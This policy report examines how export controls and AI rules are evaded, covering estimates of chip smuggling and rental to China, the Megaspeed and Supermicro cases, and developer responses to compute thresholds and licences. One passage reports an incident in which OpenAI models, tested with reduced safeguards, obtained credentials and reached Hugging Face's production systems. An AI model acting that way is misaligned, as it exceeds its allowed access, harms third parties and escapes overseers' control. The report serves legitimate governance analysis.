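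Even a company without a fixed headquarters can need something from the United States. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, started in China in 2017, moved abroad within months and for years declined to name a headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to American charges that included breaking sanctions and failing to guard against money laundering, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and stepped down as chief executive.

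Dollar clearing gave the American government only part of its leverage over Binance. The case rested largely on the exchange's American customers. Binance had said it would block them, but according to prosecutors it helped some of the most valuable ones hide their location. It could operate without a head office, but it did not want to lose those traders. The settlement still came six years after Binance started, when it was already the biggest company in its industry.

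### How much of this carries over to AI

A bank can move a deposit to another country by changing an entry in its accounts, but moving a data centre is far harder. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, as well as buildings, cooling and several billion dollars' worth of chips. Even fast builders need months to set one up, and many projects take years.

This should slow the kind of leakage that Aiyar and colleagues found. Suppose data centres outside a control have 11 per cent as much computing power as those inside it, the same proportion as the branches' lending. If the control halves the computing inside, the data centres outside would have to grow by 150 per cent to offset a third of the loss. A bank branch can expand by raising money and hiring loan officers, but a cloud company also needs more chips, and governments can restrict their sale.

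Rented computing power is more like money, because a developer can quickly switch to a provider abroad. But if the foreign data centre is full, the developer has to outbid another customer, which raises rental prices and leaves someone else with less computing. Over time, higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres where the control doesn't apply, if they can get the chips.

Model weights move even more easily than money. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The sender keeps the original, so the same model can be in many countries at once. A later treaty might lead some depositors to bring money home, but it could not recall every copy of a published model.

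The leakage rates are even harder to apply to AI than the mechanisms. A bank regulator who wants to reduce lending can accept losing a third of the effect, because the goal is to lower the total. A government that wants to keep a lead in AI might tolerate the same leakage, but one that wants to deny a capability altogether could not. AI developers may also respond more strongly than the tax evaders did, since a company that depends on computing power has more reason to find another supplier than a depositor facing a small risk of discovery has to move an account.

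The financial remedies should work best against cloud companies. Governments could look past shell companies to identify who controls a cluster, much as bank supervisors do under consolidated supervision, and apply the same rule to a customer wherever it rents. They would also have continuing power over cloud companies, which need new chips every few years just as foreign banks need access to dollar clearing. But someone who already has a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it may need nothing more from the countries that control the chip supply.

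## Court records, customs data and investigations of restricted AI chips

Chinese AI developers have got round the American chip controls mainly by lawful means. They bought chips that Nvidia had redesigned to stay within the limits, and they rented more powerful ones in other countries. Smuggling added a smaller but still large amount. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives these estimates in H100-equivalents (H100e):

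| Source of compute | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for lawful purchases are the most reliable because Nvidia and its competitors publish their sales. The figures for smuggling and renting depend heavily on assumptions.

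### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

The October 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100, left their arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Slower connections hinder training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

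In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a condition, and the new rules covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the slower H20, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025.

The 2023 limit made lawful training compute much harder to get. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, equivalent in computing power to 155,000 H100s. The H20s that followed were equivalent to 224,000 H100s, so buyers needed more than six times as many chips to get less than 1.5 times the computing power.

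*Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling study from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts China's lawful H20 imports at almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 for computing power equivalent to one H100. In one reported smuggling deal, servers with 2,400 H100s sold for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Smuggled chips were thus cheaper for a developer who mainly wanted to train models, though the H20's fast memory made it better value for running finished ones.

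### Renting chips abroad

Renting was legal because BIS did not consider providing computing power over a network to be subject to the export regulations. It gave this advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

ChinaTalk estimated the amount of rented compute by assigning a range to each known cluster that Chinese companies had built or rented abroad. Projects in Southeast Asia contributed the most, and the largest uncertainty was a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves the American company Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres elsewhere and applied a multiplier, which is largely guesswork, to account for undiscovered rentals.

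In principle, renting computing power from a cloud company leaves records that smuggling chips does not, but the US government had no routine way of seeing them. In January 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but did not put it into effect. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese-headquartered customers, and none would answer.

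ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems too pessimistic, because engineers in Beijing can easily manage a training run inside one cluster in Johor. The delay would be a serious problem for a run spread over several countries. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

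Members of Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of listed chips much as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. BIS attached a condition to the chips themselves before the bill became law.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. Those customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides licence applications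 case by case.

The restrictions apply to data centres "wherever located", depending on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. A data centre in Norway that rents enough computing to a Chinese company's Singapore office falls under the rule. Press summaries differ on this point, and CyberScoop incorrectly described the restrictions as applying to data centres in the embargoed countries.

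Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data centre or across several linked to work as one. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With fewer chips than that, a customer could hardly train a frontier model but could run one for many users.

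Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". CyberScoop described the 90 days as applying to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. The threat of future restrictions should work best on cloud companies that expect to keep buying American chips.

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the required reports are made. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to import chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one.

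The rule leaves out commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see. Chinese internet companies have a large lawful use for these systems, but the chips that run them can also train language models. Officials will therefore need to know what a cluster is doing as well as who rents it.

BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule came out during a scandal over one cloud company.

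### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that runs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, may have been involved in both renting out chips and smuggling them. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's checks of the company's sites found equipment containing about 86,000. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, could have gone to China, but some might have been in storage or in transit.

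A separate question is who used the other 86,000. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba. Under BIS's old interpretation, renting computing power to Alibaba was not in itself an export. But if Alibaba had really owned or controlled the chips, the exporter would probably have needed a licence.

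The American authorities acted slowly. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a trade news report, they opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. BIS waited until 23 November 2026 to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, a register of businesses that need a licence to receive American goods. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, hours before BIS announced the listing.

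BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion when it listed Megaspeed, which is a weaker claim than saying diversion had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reported that the American and Singaporean investigations were still open in late November.

One of the listed companies is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and that Alibaba would fight the listing. As with Toshiba in the 1980s, the open dispute began only after the authorities had acted.

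Malaysia cooperated, and its investment agency prepared to advise every data centre operator not to host or serve the listed companies. The country had 55 data centres operating in November and had approved another 62, so it had much to lose if BIS refused licences for their chips.

### From alleged cases to 660,000 H100e

Any estimate of the total number of smuggled chips has to start from known cases. Epoch AI collected smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 in court documents and news investigations, leaving out attempts that it knew had failed. The allegations covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Most of that total comes from two cases. The case involving servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed's missing chips account for about 111,000.

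Epoch AI reduced these figures because some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also applied a general discount for inaccurate reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80 per cent. At the midpoint of each range, the first step reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 190,000, and the second reduces them to about 153,000.

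The next step is to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of it, the true total is four times what they found. The table applies different detection rates to the 153,000 H100e:

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew each uncertain number at random many times, rather than using midpoints. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The simple table covers nearly the same range by varying only the detection rate. The main text gives that rate a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent and a median of 25, but a footnote gives a range of 10 to 60 per cent and a median of 24.5. Using the footnote's figures barely changes the central estimate, but raises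 the lowest total in the table from 190,000 to 255,000.

The evidence for any of these rates is thin. Epoch AI drew on estimates that the authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argued that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. That is plausible, but it also means that smuggling in late 2025 has had less time to come to light than smuggling in early 2024, so a single rate for both years may be misleading.

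A second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal and vendors can advertise. Reporters found 70 to 100 vendors in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Mid-range values of about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 146,000. With similar but wider assumptions for 2025, Epoch AI's simulation gave a two-year total equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

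Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the alleged cases. The result is a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the higher estimate because averaging skewed distributions pushes it up.

Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which makes sense only if they are wrong for different reasons. But they share some evidence. Five cases appear in both, and the Financial Times report of $1 billion in sales during the H20 ban may describe some of the Supermicro servers. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

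Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the median and more than half at the upper end. This total excludes computing that Chinese companies rented abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's central estimate for rentals lowers the smuggled share to somewhat under a quarter.

### Other estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. ChinaTalk estimated another 312,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for 2025. The table gives the central estimates in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure.

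| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's yearly figures do not add up to its total because they are medians of skewed distributions, which generally don't sum to the median of the total. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted every chip as an H100, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older, much slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, equivalent to about 2.5 H100e. The estimates therefore differ less in the number of chips than in the assumed computing power of each chip.

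The three estimates roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate, Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS method for its resale model, and all three relied on many of the same news reports. A single case can also change the results. ChinaTalk revised its median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. None of the three estimates includes foreign memory that smugglers may have supplied for Huawei's own chips.

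CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024. Sellers can exaggerate, and more than one may advertise the same chips, but the listings at least suggest an active market.

### What procurement and customs records add

Government records are better evidence of how restricted chips reach China than of how many do. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia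 to Hong Kong and China.

That is about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion at issue in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the records. But the gap is so large that public records alone cannot show whether the true total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million H100e.

### The Supermicro case

American prosecutors brought the largest case in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that most of these went on to China. Of the servers that reached China, prosecutors give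 a value only for those that arrived in April and May 2025, which they put at $510 million.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the case. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men.

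*Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) is the only available report that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The article is available only as a repost on an internet forum, so the new date is uncertain. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that a large scheme existed, but a trial would test the prosecutors' figures more thoroughly.

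The case also shows that an inspector who only counts servers may be fooled by dummies. Prosecutors say Sun helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department officer in December 2025, when the real ones were already in China.

### Enforcement and location checks

BIS had few people and little money for this work. Its budget was $191 million when CNAS reported in June 2025, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for the following year. CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in three reported cases, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. That budget had fallen in real terms while BIS took on new controls against Russia and on AI chips.

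Profits in known cases vary widely. In one deal listed by Epoch AI, chips bought for about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, chips bought for $180 million sold for $230 million. If the penalty were twice the purchase price, as in the earlier example, enforcers would have to intercept about 26 per cent of shipments like the first to deter smuggling, and 8 per cent of those like the second. A detection rate of 25 per cent includes cases that surfaced long after the smugglers had been paid, so it does not show that enforcers intercept enough shipments.

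CNAS recommended new reporting duties for chip exports, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that lets owners prove where their chips are. The software could work by measuring delay. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could therefore show that a chip was in nearby Johor rather than in China. A delayed reply can make a chip look further away than it is, but the chip cannot look closer unless someone has copied its key.

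Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported advanced chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Voluntary software mainly covers honest customers, but BIS could make location checks a condition of export licences, as CNAS suggested. The new licence requirements for Malaysia and the other four countries give BIS many more chances to do that.

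Location checks would have helped with Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors. If thousands of one buyer's chips stopped responding, investigators would have a good reason to visit within days instead of opening an inquiry months later. The checks would not have shown whether Chinese companies were renting any of the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, because rented chips would still be where their owner said they were.

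### Did the 2023 rules turn avoidance into evasion?

In October 2023, better-drafted export rules closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China. Chinese buyers may then have turned to smugglers for chips they had previously bought legally. Epoch AI writes that the tighter rules increased the incentive to smuggle, and the dates are consistent with this. CNAS researchers thought in late 2023 that the volume of smuggling was still fairly low, and prosecutors say the Supermicro scheme began around October 2023.

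But the 2023 rules coincided with other changes. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Nvidia was making far more H100s, which the 2022 rules already barred from China. Smuggling would probably have grown somewhat even if the H800 had stayed legal. Epoch AI's list of cases covers only 2024 and 2025, so it cannot show whether smuggling jumped at the end of 2023. Journalists also started looking harder for cases once the trade became news.

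The H20 ban of April 2025 is a somewhat better test because it was sudden. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in chips was smuggled over roughly the next three months, and grey-market demand seemed to fall when the US government lifted the ban in July. But buyers mostly wanted the B200, which had only recently become available in quantity and would have attracted smugglers anyway. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 can't show whether the ban increased smuggling either, because it assumed that each vendor sold more during the ban.

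Much of the lawful avoidance also continued in other forms after the rules were tightened in October 2023. Chinese customers bought about 245,000 H100e in Nvidia H20s and a similar AMD chip, and rented about a million more abroad. Smuggling supplied another 452,000 to 660,000 H100e, or between a quarter and a third of the compute that Chinese companies got by going round the new rules. The wording of the 2023 rules probably pushed some buyers into breaking the law, particularly those who wanted to train models in China, but more of the demand moved to another lawful route.

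The November 2026 rule closes much of that route. Chinese developers could respond by using more domestic chips, applying for licences or buying from smugglers. If smuggled chips replaced a fifth of the rented compute over a year, they would add about 200,000 H100e, or about 40 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. Lawful H200s could meet some of the demand, but Beijing has been holding up their import. If the rule is driving renters to smugglers, the earliest evidence should be a rise in resale premiums in China after 17 February 2027, when the 90 days run out.

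## How AI developers respond to licences and training thresholds

Rules on models mostly apply to large American companies that operate openly and want to sell to the public in the places that make the rules. Smuggling is of little use to them. If they bypass a rule, they will probably do it lawfully, by changing where they train a model, how they train it or who they let use it.

### The rules in force

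The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission could enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so an American developer can't escape them by keeping its offices and chips out of Europe.

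California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* defines these as outcomes that could cause more than fifty deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law requires no licence, so a developer that has published its plan and a report on the model can release it without waiting for approval. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

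On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department went much further and told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

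The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, under the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the use of these powers against all foreigners unprecedented. It also considered treating the use of a model over the internet as an export novel, given BIS's earlier advice on remote access.

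On 26 June the department exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos requirement. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic complied and worked with the government, while one of its customers sued. But the controls lasted only 18 days, too short a time to show how a developer would behave under permanent licensing.

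Congress is considering permanent rules for advanced AI. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it "a full-on licensing regime". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model, and its AI testing centre, CAISI, could require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards.

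Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Ansari estimates that training compute for leading models doubles about every six months, so the largest runs could use eight times as much compute by then.

### Moving offices or data centres

Companies often warn that AI laws will drive them away. In 2024 OpenAI said that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Such warnings are also lobbying arguments, so companies' actions are better evidence. There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters to escape a law on models. But SB 53, a milder California law, is a weak test of the warnings because it requires little of developers and defines them by the models they train rather than where they are based. It would probably still cover a company that moved to Texas and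 kept selling to Californians.

Many of the largest clusters are outside California. xAI built one in Memphis, and OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. Work on both began before SB 53 became law, and land and quick access to electricity are enough to explain their locations. Plentiful energy and a government eager to invest are likewise enough to explain why OpenAI and its partners chose Abu Dhabi for the one-gigawatt cluster they announced in May 2025.

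A cluster in Abu Dhabi does not exempt its owner from the current rules on models, because neither the EU's threshold nor California's depends on where the chips are. It could help a developer avoid a future American law that covered only training in the United States. The American government has already drafted a remedy, the diffusion rule, which it later withdrew. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule would have controlled certain model weights produced abroad on advanced chips if those chips were made with American technology or equipment.

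Smaller companies find it easier to move. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. But Manus built its product on other companies' models, and it probably wanted easier access to American investors, so its move is better evidence of how companies respond to investment rules than of how they respond to training thresholds.

### The Brussels effect

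The usual fear about relocation is a race to the bottom, in which companies go wherever the rules are lightest and governments weaken their own rules to keep them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the opposite often happens. Under what she calls the Brussels effect, companies that want access to the EU's market adopt its rules for their business everywhere. She gives five conditions for this:

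- The market is large.
- Its regulators are capable of enforcing the rules.
- The rules are strict.
- Whatever the rules target cannot easily move elsewhere.
- Companies find it costly to run separate versions for different markets.

The AI Act meets the fourth condition well because it applies according to where the customers are. OpenAI cannot move its European users out of Europe, whereas a depositor could move dollars from New York to London. Whether the fifth condition is met depends on the duty. A developer needs to test a model for dangerous capabilities only once, and then gains little by selling an untested version elsewhere. Access is much easier to divide by region, since a company can block users in one region or exclude them in its licence terms.

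Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused. Several signatories had already published similar safety plans, so signing may have changed little, even though it looks like the Brussels effect, in which EU rules shape how companies behave outside the EU.

American states have so far copied one another's rules rather than undercut them. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's law inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft also closely tracks the state laws. None of the three bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety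 Legislation* (2026).

Some controls also appear to be weakening. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy opponents. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought a higher compute threshold would fit an apparent move to lighten AI regulation in Europe. Governments may make such concessions because they fear that companies will leave, but ordinary lobbying could produce the same result without any company threatening to move.

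### Keeping products out of the EU

Meta has withheld models from Europe more openly than its competitors. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the image-and-text models.

Meta can hardly have withheld its image models from Europeans because of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Those models were almost certainly below it, and Meta let Europeans use its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's duties for models above the threshold were also still a year away. Privacy law is a better explanation, because Meta was then in a dispute with European regulators over training on Facebook and Instagram posts.

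Other delays also had more to do with older laws. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but waited until July to launch it in the EU, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple held back AI features in the EU in 2024, citing its competition rules for large platforms, and introduced most of them the following April. These companies withheld products when they considered a rule costly or unclear, but they did not keep them out of the European market for long.

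It is unknown how much longer Europeans wait because of the AI Act. Companies also launch at home first because they have too few chips to serve everyone or need to translate the product. A useful study would compare launch dates before and after August 2025 for models just above and just below the threshold.

### Staying under the threshold

A numerical threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Economists look for this behaviour by counting how many cases fall just below a legal limit. Many French labour rules start to apply at 50 employees, for example, and France has unusually many companies with 49.

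Nobody seems to have published such a test for AI models, and it would be difficult. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counted only about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Most leading developers don't disclose their training compute, so researchers must estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a model that its developer held to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵, and errors that large would hide any bunching. Developers could also report too low a figure.

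A model may fall below a training threshold for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses at each step) for each token (a piece of text). DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). DeepSeek's limited supply of chips explains that figure at least as well as European law does.

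The EU threshold also gives frontier developers little incentive to stay below it. They would have to use far less training compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent impact. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had made no commitment. Smaller developers are more likely to keep models just below the threshold deliberately, because their best models would be close to it anyway.

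### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers can also improve a model without a much larger training run. They have traditionally used most of their computing power for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which it had trained further with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful answers. o1 also does better when it can use more computing power to answer a question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047.

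EU and Californian rules both cover reinforcement learning. The AI Act's preamble counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 names reinforcement learning explicitly. But the law counts all operations equally, even though one spent on reinforcement learning can add more capability than one spent on pretraining. A developer can therefore build a more capable model while staying under the same threshold.

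The thresholds do not count inference, the computing used to run a finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost $100. A company might pay that to find a serious flaw in its software, but it could not run a free chatbot at that price. The paper suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

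The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) also warns that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. But developers probably did not turn to reinforcement learning to avoid regulation. It improved results quickly, and DeepSeek adopted it too, even though Chinese law has no compute threshold to avoid. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but both were still well above the EU's threshold. A threshold can therefore lose much of its effect even if no developer is trying to avoid it.

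### Using models without releasing them

A release licence doesn't stop a developer from using an unreleased model to write code, do research or help train its successor. Some delay between training and release is normal. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment that no law required. Slow or uncertain approval would give developers another reason to keep a model unreleased for longer. Outsiders rarely know when a developer starts using a model internally, so they can't tell whether the rules have already had this effect.

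Testing inside a company can also cause harm outside it. In July 2026 several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test that the company believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A release licence would not have applied to the test. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) discusses the incident and argues that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release.

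SB 53 covers some of this activity by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and the AI Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers' safety plans to cover decisions about internal use, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic also restricted internal use, but only by the company's foreign employees.

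### Publishing the weights

Some rules give developers a reason to publish a model's weights. The AI Act exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The American diffusion rule would not have controlled published weights, so a developer could have avoided its licence requirement by publishing them.

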